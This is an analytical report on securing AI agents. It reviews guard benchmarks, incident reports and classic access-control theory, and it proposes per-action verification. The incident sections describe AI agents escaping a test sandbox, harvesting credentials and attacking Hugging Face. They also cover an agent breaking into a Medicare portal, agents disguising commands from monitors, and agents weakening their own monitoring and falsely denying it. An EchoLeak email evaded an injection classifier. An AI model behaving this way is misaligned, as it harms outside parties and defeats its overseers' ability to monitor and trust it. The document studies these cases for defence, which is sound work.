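None of these tests put an agent on a working company's network. Anthropic's red-teamers attacked a chatbot with questions chosen in advance, and Sharma and colleagues say the classifiers might perform differently in other settings. In *ATBench*, software generated the tool results. A guard can judge what is in the record of an agent's run, but that record would leave out most of a real company's permissions, exceptions and unwritten habits.

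The benchmarks also define unsafe behaviour differently. *TRACE* (2026) notes that many of them test whether a tool call obeys an explicit constraint, while others look for signs of danger spread across a long run. This may be one reason guards perform so unevenly. StepGuard, another guard for single calls, recognised at least 98.2 percent of both safe and unsafe calls in one collection, but only 52.4 percent of one of the two types in another. A company therefore can't assume a guard's published score will hold for its own agents.

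Another problem is that about half of the runs in *ATBench* are unsafe. A company would switch off agents that went wrong that often. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe and GPT-5.4 kept its error rates from the benchmark, it would raise about 400 false alarms for every unsafe run. This estimate is too pessimistic, because many of the safe runs in *ATBench* are nearly identical to unsafe ones, except that the agent handled the danger correctly. Ordinary runs should be easier to clear, but the benchmark does not measure how much easier.

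A company could get a realistic false-positive rate for a guard, which matters a great deal to anyone who works with the agent, by copying Anthropic's silent trial. It could run the guard on a month of its agents' real work without letting it block anything, and have people check what it flagged. The trial would not reveal dangerous actions the guard missed, which the company may discover only after they cause damage.

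## Incident reports from agents with internal access

Incident reports cover agents on real networks with real permissions, which the benchmarks leave out. For each incident, it helps to know whether a filter was present, whether it could have detected the problem, what the agent could access, and which internal check was missing.

The best-documented incident is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26.

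### A sealed test with one open service

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. The agents could reach one shared service, an internal store of software packages called Artifactory, which could fetch packages from the internet. By design, many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

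OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally keep its models from dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. The incident is therefore evidence about network boundaries and what OpenAI trusted behind them, not about how well content filters work.

The trouble began two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, which required no exploit because the shared credential let them write files. By May 26 agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then, but the people in charge of incident response did not learn how significant it was.

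On June 26 agents exploited another flaw to give the shared credential administrator access. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Unlike Target's security team, which had not reacted to its alerts at all, OpenAI's responders investigated. They traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, and it continued.

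On July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed the store. OpenAI then discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the store offline, rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new workloads. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Early on July 8 agents were on the internet again, and that afternoon they had a new message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent built the board with requests that needed no login. Removing the shared credential had not helped much because the rebuilt store still accepted writes without one.

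On July 9, one agent tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then used a previously unknown flaw to get out through the package store, the one service OpenAI had left within reach. The firewall rule had worked as intended, but the sandbox's security also depended on that service.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from July 8. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

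### Inside Hugging Face

On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The next day agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets and then run the agents' commands. Hugging Face is built to accept datasets from strangers, so it could not simply block uploads, just as SolarWinds customers could not simply block software updates.

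The agents ran code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. In under 13 hours they went from one process on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. They did this by collecting credentials on each system and using them on the next, much as a human intruder would. They used Hugging Face's VPN credentials to get past the network protections around its source code, and downloaded four private code repositories.

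Some internal checks held. One agent obtained temporary credentials for a server that let it read information about that machine. When it tried to list more of the cluster and read the cluster's stored secrets, the system blocked it, as the principle of least privilege requires. Other agents, however, had found more powerful credentials elsewhere.

Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. In its later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. It also counted about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. A person approving each one around the clock would have had about 22 seconds per action.

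Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a language model that picks out related signals in security logs. It lists better alerting among its repairs, so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had moved between its clusters over a weekend, so slow weekend alerting may have given them extra time.

OpenAI noticed the breach later than its victim, Hugging Face. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 19, an alert about unusual use of credentials on its own network led OpenAI to discover what had happened. By then, agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster on that network. Monitoring systems are as obvious a target as access controls, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that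 the agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

Filters did affect the aftermath. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, a false positive at a bad time. The company complained that such guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did the analysis on its own machines instead, using GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. Hugging Face added that this was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

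### OpenAI's tests of its own safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI applied several of its normal safeguards to the affected runs or to new runs of the same test, and concluded that they would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Some of the results are much stronger evidence for this than others.

The production classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk answers in ExploitGym, which asks models to hack. A classifier that recognises hacking would flag the assigned work as well as the break-in, so it would have prevented the incident by blocking the test itself. Blocking is the right outcome when a member of the public asks a chatbot to attack a server. But a company with its own security testers needs a classifier that can tell whether an agent has gone beyond its task, and the ExploitGym result does not show that the production classifiers can do this.

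OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and harness that its coding product uses. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise systems outside the task could drop to less than one percent of its earlier level. This reduction came from neither a filter nor a check on actions, and it depends on the model continuing to follow its instructions. If the same ratio had held for the 700 agents that joined the attack, fewer than seven would have remained. They might never have organised themselves, or one of them might have found the credentials anyway.

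OpenAI's test of its action reviewer, auto-review, is the result most relevant to claim D, that checking each action catches what filters miss. Auto-review is a second model that examines tool calls requiring elevated permissions before they run, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run. Agents had taken these actions against real systems, so they make better test cases than those in most benchmarks.

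Still, the figure is hard to use. OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested, what share of dangerous actions "most" stands for, or how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged. The reviewer also examines only calls that need elevated permissions, and the agents' first notes to each other needed only their ordinary access to the package store. Recorded runs also can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal, and the agent did respond on July 9 when the firewall blocked it. The figure could instead understate the reviewer's effect, since blocking one early step might have made all the later ones impossible, and only a live test could settle this.

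OpenAI's fourth result concerns monitoring the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitors would do on an incident nobody has seen. A page would not have been enough in any case, since staff had received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach.

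All of these safeguards need an accurate record of what the agent did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained small-scale fakes of this kind. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read. Even so, a company's reviewer should receive each call from software the agent cannot change.

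These are one company's retrospective tests of its own products, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the results. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their work did not include checking its claims.

### Changes to networks and access

OpenAI responded first by cutting connections. Starting July 20, it blocked the research sandboxes' access to the package store. It later removed the store from that environment, and for a time it blocked all outbound connections from every workload. Responders also deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

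Most of OpenAI's longer-term design consists of boundaries, which are layered because any one of them may fail. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service. They must run inside virtual machines, with one layer of network isolation around the sandbox and an independent one around the whole cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that workloads can still reach, and adding controls to keep a compromised workload from rewriting its own network rules.

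OpenAI has chosen to monitor reasoning and tool calls in its research environment and to interrupt a run when something looks wrong. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, uses tools in training or evaluation. This approach is close to what Rose and colleagues recommended for company networks, but it does not verify each action.

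The run continued on June 27 because nobody had concluded that it must stop. One change addresses this by requiring staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, so the whole response could take an hour. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents needed most of a day to spread, but too slow for an agent that can delete a database with one command. OpenAI says its eventual goal for severe cases is a fully automatic shutdown.

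In its first public statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) accepted that strict controls would slow its research. In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, was still on hold. OpenAI has not published a figure for how much the new controls slowed its work, which other companies would want to know before adopting similar ones.

### An email that passed the filter

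EchoLeak, from 2025, offers better evidence on filters because one was running. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers an employee's questions from their email, files and chats. An outsider sends the employee an email with planted instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot about something related, Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents, and the instructions lead it to send confidential details out without the employee clicking on anything.

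Microsoft had a classifier to detect planted instructions. The email reportedly got past it by addressing the human reader and never mentioning an AI, so that it read like ordinary office advice. The classifier was in the right place and had the whole text, but it misclassified the email. The same difficulty arose with the detector that passed the note about deleting a tracking file.

Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. It lacked a rule, of the kind information-flow labels enforce, limiting where internal data could go once Copilot was working from material that included an outsider's text. Microsoft did have fixed rules that removed outside links from Copilot's answers and limited the sites from which the page could load content, but the researchers found gaps in those as well. EchoLeak got past both the classifier and the fixed rules behind it, which makes it a difficult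 case for advocates of either approach.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which fixed it and said no customers had been affected. One successful email proves that the filter could miss an attack, but it isn't enough to calculate a miss rate, because nobody outside Microsoft knows how many planted emails the filter had stopped.

### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government presented to parliament.

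According to OpenAI's notification, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported possible intrusions into three other government systems.

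The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so this incident, like the first, does not test filters. It does show that a filter would have had to check what the agent sent to the portal, where the evidence was. The task was innocent, so the request alone gave a classifier no reason to stop it. A classifier that read the agent's messages and could recognize hacking might have caught them.

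Unlike the other agents, this one had no internal access to the system it damaged, and the portal's weakness was an ordinary one for a public website. OpenAI was the one missing an internal check. An agent doing statistical research needs to read web pages and perhaps fill in a search form. A rule limiting it to those actions would have been difficult to write, because the portal accepted the agent's instructions through the same interface that the public uses for queries. But stopping an agent after a site first refuses it non-public data seems feasible, and would have helped here.

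OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff noticed it about a day and a half later. The tabled documents contain no indication that the agency had detected the agent independently.

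### Agents that weakened their monitoring

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that one agent then falsely denied what it had done. No attacker was involved. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but had no explanation it found satisfactory.

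A filter on the instructions would have found nothing, because the instructions were routine. A filter on the agent's final message could not have determined whether the denial in it was true, because that requires comparing the denial with the record of the agent's actions.

The missing check is easier to identify here than in the other cases. An agent's permissions should not extend to the system that monitors it. This fixed rule doesn't require anyone to judge the agent's intentions, so it would work equally well whether the agent was careless, confused or malicious. It may be harder to apply in a research company, where engineers often ask agents to work on the monitoring software.

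### Sorting the cases

| Incident | Filter present | Could it have seen the problem? | What the agent could reach | Missing internal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, off for the test | Yes, but it would have flagged the assigned work too | A shared package store, and through it the internet | Isolation of the store, and a duty to stop after an alert |
| EchoLeak | Yes | Yes, and it passed the email | All that the employee could read | A reliable limit on where internal data may go |
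| Medicare portal | Usual public safeguards absent | Not in the task, possibly in the agent's messages to the portal | The open internet | A limit on what the agent may do to outside sites |
| Weakened monitoring | Unclear | Not in the instructions | Controls on its own monitoring | A bar on changing them |

EchoLeak is the only one of the four incidents that supports claim A, that some hostile content gets past any filter. The Hugging Face incident doesn't show whether filters would have worked, because OpenAI had turned them off. Finding out would require at least repeating the test with the classifiers on and an assignment they don't block.

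The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence for claim B, that few internal checks cover what an agent does behind the boundary. In each of the two companies' networks involved, one foothold led to administrator access. The claim doesn't quite fit OpenAI, which had a firewall that blocked the agent and a tool that raised an alert two weeks before the breach. Its weak points were a service that every sandbox trusted and a decision to let the run continue. Most companies don't remove their agents' safeguards, tell them to hack and give them impossible tasks, so the incident probably exaggerates how hard an ordinary agent would push against its limits, though one with broad access may not need to push against them.

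The Medicare breach establishes Claim C, that harm can start inside with no hostile input, since one well-documented case is enough. Someone asked for research on medical spending, and the agent broke into a government server. The two monitoring cases also support the claim, though OpenAI is the only source for them.

The Hugging Face incident fits claim C less well than it first appears to. No outsider attacked OpenAI, but the task was to exploit software, and many agents joined in only after reading what other agents had written. One had reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a deadline of six minutes, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. In effect, one agent had injected a prompt into another. An input filter on that message would have had to classify a two-letter word, and the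 correct classification depended entirely on who had the authority to write it.

### Which incidents become public

Companies choose what they disclose, and their first accounts tend to be more favorable to them. OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity and did not mention the June 27 alert, which became public in August. Axios noted that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both announced that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The two companies may have only just looked for such incidents. The timing of these reports depends on when companies search their records and decide to publish.

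Outside investigators help, but their work has limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked Wijk and colleagues to examine only July 7 to 13. The investigators say the period began on June 26, although almost all the transcripts they read were from July 7 or later. They spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some of their drafting choices.

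No one publishes a count of uneventful runs either. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs, but that total would give an incident rate only if OpenAI also published how many incidents the review found, by a stated definition, and how many it probably missed. Many training runs also give an agent little opportunity to harm anyone. Dividing the 700 attackers in the July test by the tens of thousands of agents in it would not give a reliable rate, because the agents recruited one another and many had a task with no solution.

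Three of the four incidents involve OpenAI's internal agents and were reported by OpenAI. That may reflect how much OpenAI has searched and published as much as how its agents behave. The fourth is a flaw that researchers demonstrated before any known attacker used it. None of the four involves the kind of agent most companies would install, which reads support tickets, queries a database and sends email under an employee's login. A retailer whose agent deleted the wrong table, for example, would have little reason to disclose it publicly.

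## Design analysis: what verifying every action requires

EchoLeak was possible because Copilot was authorised to read the files an attacker wanted. The US Air Force had a similar worry about people in 1972. It wanted staff with different security clearances to share one computer, and asked a panel of specialists how to control a malicious user who was entitled to log in. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that existing defences put a barrier around the computer and its users. The Air Force gave everyone inside the barrier the top clearance, which eliminated the insider threat only "by definition". Anderson's report and three later works on access control supply most of what a designer needs to check every action an agent takes.

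### The reference monitor

Anderson proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every request, and be small enough to test completely.

The Honeywell 635, a computer of the time, failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, to read or write a file, and most of GCOS III ran with that check suspended. Counting the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

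An agent with a shell creates the same gap. The retailer's harness can check the command that reruns the export script, but the script may then open hundreds of files and connections unchecked. One remedy is to check at a lower level. AEGIS, the system that Li and colleagues built for shared supercomputers, records the requests that an agent's programs make to the operating system, so it records the opening of a file whether the agent opens it directly or through a script. However, AEGIS sends these records to its verifier at intervals, so it can suspend a job that has started copying data but may be too late to prevent the first copy.

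Another remedy is to remove the agent's shell. Anderson thought that even the computers of 1972 could run a fairly secure database service, as long as users could only make queries, not write programs. An agent with five narrow tools is easier to control for the same reason, but it can do less. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, recommends that a company afraid of losing its production database remove the delete action from its agents' tools. Clinton, who is Anthropic's deputy head of security, warns that an agent with an engineer's browser or command line could still use it to delete the database.

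To be tamper-proof, the monitor has to run outside the model and outside any machine the agent controls. A line in the prompt that forbids outside email is not a monitor, because the model may ignore it. In remote sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the login token to each request to a connected service, so the sandbox never holds the token. A hijacked agent therefore can't steal the token, though it can still misuse it by sending a harmful request through the proxy. All outgoing traffic also has to pass through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure, and the traffic can reach only approved destinations.

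A language model that reviews actions cannot meet Anderson's third condition, because nobody can test its response to every possible request. It can still be useful, but it shouldn't be the last line of defence. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) separates enforced rules from advisory checks, such as a review model, and recommends never relying on advisory checks alone to prevent an effect that must not happen.

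### Least privilege and complete mediation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles. One is complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone's rights may have changed. For example, if a contractor's agent is checked only when it starts work at nine, it may still have the contractor's access at noon, an hour after the contract ended.

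They also recommended refusing access unless a rule permits it. If a list of permitted actions omits a harmless one, the system blocks it and somebody complains, but the omission of a dangerous action from a list of forbidden ones may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

A third principle is to share as few mechanisms as possible between users, since any shared mechanism could carry information from one to another. OpenAI's agents turned one such mechanism, the package store, into a message board.

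Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program because an agent's needs change from task to task. OpenAI's guide suggests giving each task its own token, which records the task's purpose and who started it. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials that each work only for one resource and action. The retailer's agent might receive permission until noon to read the export log, rerun one script and email the finance list.

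Somebody still has to decide what the task needs. In AEGIS, a user can write the limits, choose a template or have a language model infer the limits from the task description. The last option is convenient, but it again relies on a model's judgement. The model should at least set the limits before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written.

Even a carefully limited agent may find a route that its designers overlooked. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to incidents. It could read production logs, post on the company's chat system and draft documents, but it could not change code. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it to a newer model without giving it new tools or permissions. During an incident, the agent found the cause before the responsible person arrived. It then messaged another agent, which could write code, and asked it for a fix.

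A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so the case ended well. But the limits on the first agent's tools had not stopped it from getting another agent to write code. A company therefore has to check other agents as indirect routes, along with scripts and shared services. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, an article in a newsletter about agents in business, proposes that when one agent delegates work to another, the second should receive only part of the first one's authority. This rule would prevent an agent from gaining power by asking a more powerful one for help, but it would also have prevented this useful fix.

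Taking authority away can also cause problems. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that if an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it, letting the person finish may be unsafe and cutting them off may be disruptive. OpenAI adds that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. A token may remain valid after the agent stops, and work already under way may continue after the token is revoked, so responders need to be able to do both. Neither operation can recall a sent email, so the company needs to require a delay or an approval before any action that can't be undone.

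### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem takes its name from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the incident, which happened about eleven years earlier. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and they could name a file where it would save debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics about its own use. To save these statistics, it had permission to write files in its home directory.

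Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging information. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there and let it overwrite the file.

Hardy concluded that the compiler went wrong because it had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using. It should have used its own authority for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two kinds of authority. By then, the rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

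Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove the holder may access a particular object. The compiler would hold a ticket for its statistics file, and the customer would give the compiler another for the debugging file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it, and knowing the file's name would not help them gain access.

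Brauchler recommends a similar protection for agents, routing everything an agent does through the user's own session so that the agent can't do more for a user than the user could do alone. This would have protected Tymshare's bills, but it doesn't stop an outsider from planting instructions in an email, because the outsider wants to use the authority of the employee who receives it.

Capabilities help more if they are narrow. If an agent's only capability is to reply to one conversation, rather than to email anyone, it can't send a file to an address that a stranger has planted in the text.

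Tymshare's programmers knew which line of the compiler's code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging file, so they could attach the right authority to each. With a language model, nobody can reliably tell which sentence in a prompt led it to request an action, so software outside the model has to record where the text came from.

The agent also needs an identity of its own. If it uses only the analyst's login, the log can't show whether the analyst or the agent deleted a table. This seems to conflict with Brauchler's advice to use the employee's session, but a request can carry both identities and the task as well. The agent may then do only what all three permit:

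permitted = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means "what these have in common". If the analyst is allowed to delete tables but the task is only to repair an export, the agent is not allowed to delete tables.

### What a monitor can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by watching what a program does. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which ones, considering monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. These monitors have no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

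Such a monitor can enforce only "safety properties". These are rules that some bad thing never happens, where any violation occurs at a definite point and nothing afterwards can repair it. In symbols, if a run σ breaks the rule, there must be some step i such that

every run that begins with σ[..i] also breaks the rule

where σ[..i] means the first i steps. "Never delete the customer table" is a safety property, because a run that deletes the table has broken the rule, whatever comes next.

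Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read", so it needs only one bit of memory. It moves to the second state when the program reads a file, and from then on it allows everything except sending. This rule would stop an agent from emailing a supplier after reading the salary file.

The rule also blocks harmless work. The retailer's agent has to read the export log before it emails the finance team, so it could never finish its task. Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a policy by enforcing a stricter one, but that the stricter policy may forbid harmless runs, or in the extreme case all runs.

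Keeping information secret still requires stricter rules. Suppose an agent reads a confidential plan to close a shop and then emails the shop's landlord to propose a meeting on Tuesday. The email reveals nothing about the plan if the agent would have proposed Tuesday anyway. But if it would have proposed Wednesday had the shop been staying open, a landlord who knows this can infer the closure. The agent's actions are identical in both cases, so a monitor that sees only those actions can't distinguish them. To stop the leaks, it must also block some harmless emails.

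Schneider's result also explains why monitors have trouble enforcing required steps, which agents in the long benchmark runs sometimes left out. A rule that the agent must revoke temporary access within an hour is a safety property, because the monitor can detect when the hour is up. Without a deadline, the rule isn't a safety property, because the agent could always still revoke the access later. But stopping the agent when the hour is up would leave the access open, so the monitor must also be able to revoke it. Later theoretical work proved that monitors that can insert or suppress actions can enforce more rules than those that can only stop a program.

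### Requirements for an agent

These works lead to eight requirements. The table applies each of them to the retailer's agent.

| Requirement | Basis | What it means for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| An identity separate from the user's | Hardy's two sources of authority | The log lists the agent, the analyst and the task |
| Short-lived authority for one task | Least privilege | Access to the export script ends at noon |
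| An enforcement point outside the model | Anderson's reference monitor | A proxy holds the database password and the mail token |
| Coverage of indirect routes | Complete mediation | The export script is subject to the same file and network rules as the agent |
| A record of where data came from | Hardy's compiler, which mixed its sources | The supplier's ticket keeps the label "outsider" |
| Memory of earlier actions | Schneider's two-state monitor | Reading salaries rules out later email to suppliers |
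| A verifier the agent cannot alter | Anderson's ban on tampering | The agent has no access to its own rules or logs |
| A way to stop or undo | Saltzer and Schroeder on withdrawing access | Deleted tables stay recoverable for a week |

A company that can't do all of this at once should probably start with the enforcement point, because most of the other measures depend on it. An agent can ignore a task limit that exists only in its prompt, and a label has no effect unless something blocks actions based on it. Recoverable deletion is a good second step because it doesn't require judging the agent's behaviour, and it helps just as much when the agent has simply made a mistake.

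### The decision and the label rule

For each tool call, the verifier computes a function:

d(s, a, r, c) ∈ {allow, deny, ask}

The subject s is the agent, together with its user and task. The action a is the operation the agent requests, and the resource r is the target of that operation. The context c covers everything else the rules depend on, such as the time, the agent's earlier actions and the labels on its data. If no rule permits the call, the answer is "deny". If several rules apply, the strictest answer takes precedence, so "deny" overrides "ask", and "ask" overrides "allow".

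"Ask" means that a person has to approve the call. In Brauchler's example of how this can go wrong, an agent asks its user to approve a friend request and then uses the approval to transfer money. The harness should therefore write the question from the actual call, without relying on the model's description. The approval should cover only that call, with that recipient and that amount.

Labels need a rule for what happens when an agent combines data. The principle is that a result carries the restrictions of everything it was made from. Let readers(x) be the people who may see an item x, and let sources(x) be the people who supplied it. If the agent produces y from x₁ to xₙ, then

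readers(y) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

sources(y) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)

The first line keeps only the readers who may see every input. The second combines (∪) the sources of all the inputs. Suppose the analyst and the finance team may see the sales figures, while the analyst and the supplier may see the support ticket. Only the analyst may then see a summary of both, and the summary counts as partly the supplier's work. The verifier allows the agent to send an item only if every recipient is among that item's readers.

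The idea predates AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder describe ADEPT, a prototype that gave every output file the highest secrecy level the program had encountered during its run. Agents require similar caution because anything in an agent's prompt may influence what it writes next. Brauchler argues that a model should be trusted only as much as the least trusted input it has received.

Applied strictly, the rule soon makes an agent useless, because after a morning of reading email, everything the agent writes has a long list of outside sources and hardly any permitted readers. A person can lift a restriction after checking the data, but that takes time. Designers can also split the work between two models. In one of Brauchler's examples, a customer wants a raincoat, and a model with few privileges reads the product reviews, any of which could contain planted instructions. This model passes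 only a coat's number to a second model, which can make purchases but never receives the text of the reviews.

If there are eight coats, the number carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. An attacker who writes a fake review may influence which coat the agent recommends, but can't use those three bits to tell the second model to delete the customer's account. The design suits shopping, where the useful result is one item from a list, but works much less well for summarising the reviews, because the useful result is then text.

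### A planted request in the morning email

Suppose a personnel officer tells a mail assistant to deal with the morning's routine email. One message is from an attacker posing as the company's pension provider. The attacker writes that the provider is updating its records and asks for the home address of an employee, Dana Cole, through a form on a website the attacker owns.

The assistant reads the message, looks up Cole's personnel record and requests permission to submit the form. The verifier receives this information:

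- **Subject:** the mail assistant, for the personnel officer, on the task "deal with routine email"
- **Action:** submit a web form
- **Resource:** the outside website
- **Context:** the form contains Cole's address, which only Cole and personnel staff may see, and the assistant has read an outsider's message in this session

| Check | What it asks | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this the officer's assistant? | Allow | Its token is valid, and the officer logged in with a second factor on a company laptop |
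| Permission | May it read personnel records and submit web forms? | Allow | The officer does both regularly and has given the assistant the same rights |
| Label | May the website's owner see the address? | Deny | The owner is not among the permitted readers |
| Intent | Does this serve what the officer asked for? | Probably ask | A pension update could be routine, but the officer never mentioned one |

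The identity and permission checks work correctly but find nothing, because the attacker has not stolen a token or changed anyone's rights. The central difficulty in applying zero trust to agents is that it verifies who is making a request, and a hijacked agent is correctly authenticated.

Narrower permissions would have changed the result. Clinton suggests that an agent that handles email and also reads the web should by default only save drafts for a person to send. Valenzuela, in *The Agent Identity Problem*, would give each agent a fixed list of permitted actions when the company installs it. If that list had included only reading messages and drafting replies, the permission check would have blocked the form. Least privilege is therefore the part of zero trust that helps most here, but it works only when the company can do without the agent taking the blocked action. An officer who submits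 pension forms every week may want the assistant to submit them.

The label check doesn't depend on how the message is worded. An attacker could fool an output filter by having the assistant disguise the address in a code, but this wouldn't get past the label check, because the label applies to whatever the assistant writes after reading the record. However, the check would also block a genuine request from the pension provider until somebody added the provider to the permitted readers. It also wouldn't stop a planted message that asked the assistant to cancel a job interview, because no confidential data would be sent. For that, the verifier would need a rule based on sources, such as asking the officer before an outsider's message can change the calendar.

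The intent check is the most flexible and the least predictable. A reviewer that reads the planted message may be misled by it, as the assistant was. A reviewer that sees only the officer's instruction and the proposed call is harder to manipulate, but it has less information for recognising a genuine pension update.

OpenAI gives an example that involves no attacker. An agent that processes invoices discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount are within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. An identity check and a spending limit would let the payment through, and a label check probably would too. Only a check of the action against the task would catch the problem. If the task comes with a list of permitted steps, a fixed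 rule can do this check. Otherwise, a person or another system has to judge what the task includes.

### Anthropic's guide and its critics

Anthropic's zero trust guide, published in May 2026, calls for identities that are hard to forge, permissions limited to each task, and protection of the agent's memory against planted text. It sorts its recommendations into three tiers by an organisation's maturity and tolerance for risk.

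Anthropic's zero-trust guide for AI agents calls for a new authorisation decision at every action only in its top tier, according to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026). The lowest tier already requires short-lived tokens and refusal by default. The middle tier, which the guide recommends for most organisations, adds permissions that vary with circumstances such as the time and the sensitivity of the data. Anthropic thus treats per-action authorisation as a goal for the most exposed organisations, though it expects each tier's standards to move down to the tier below over time. Pomerium sells access control for agents, so it has a reason to welcome stricter standards, but it acknowledges that most companies would stop short of them.

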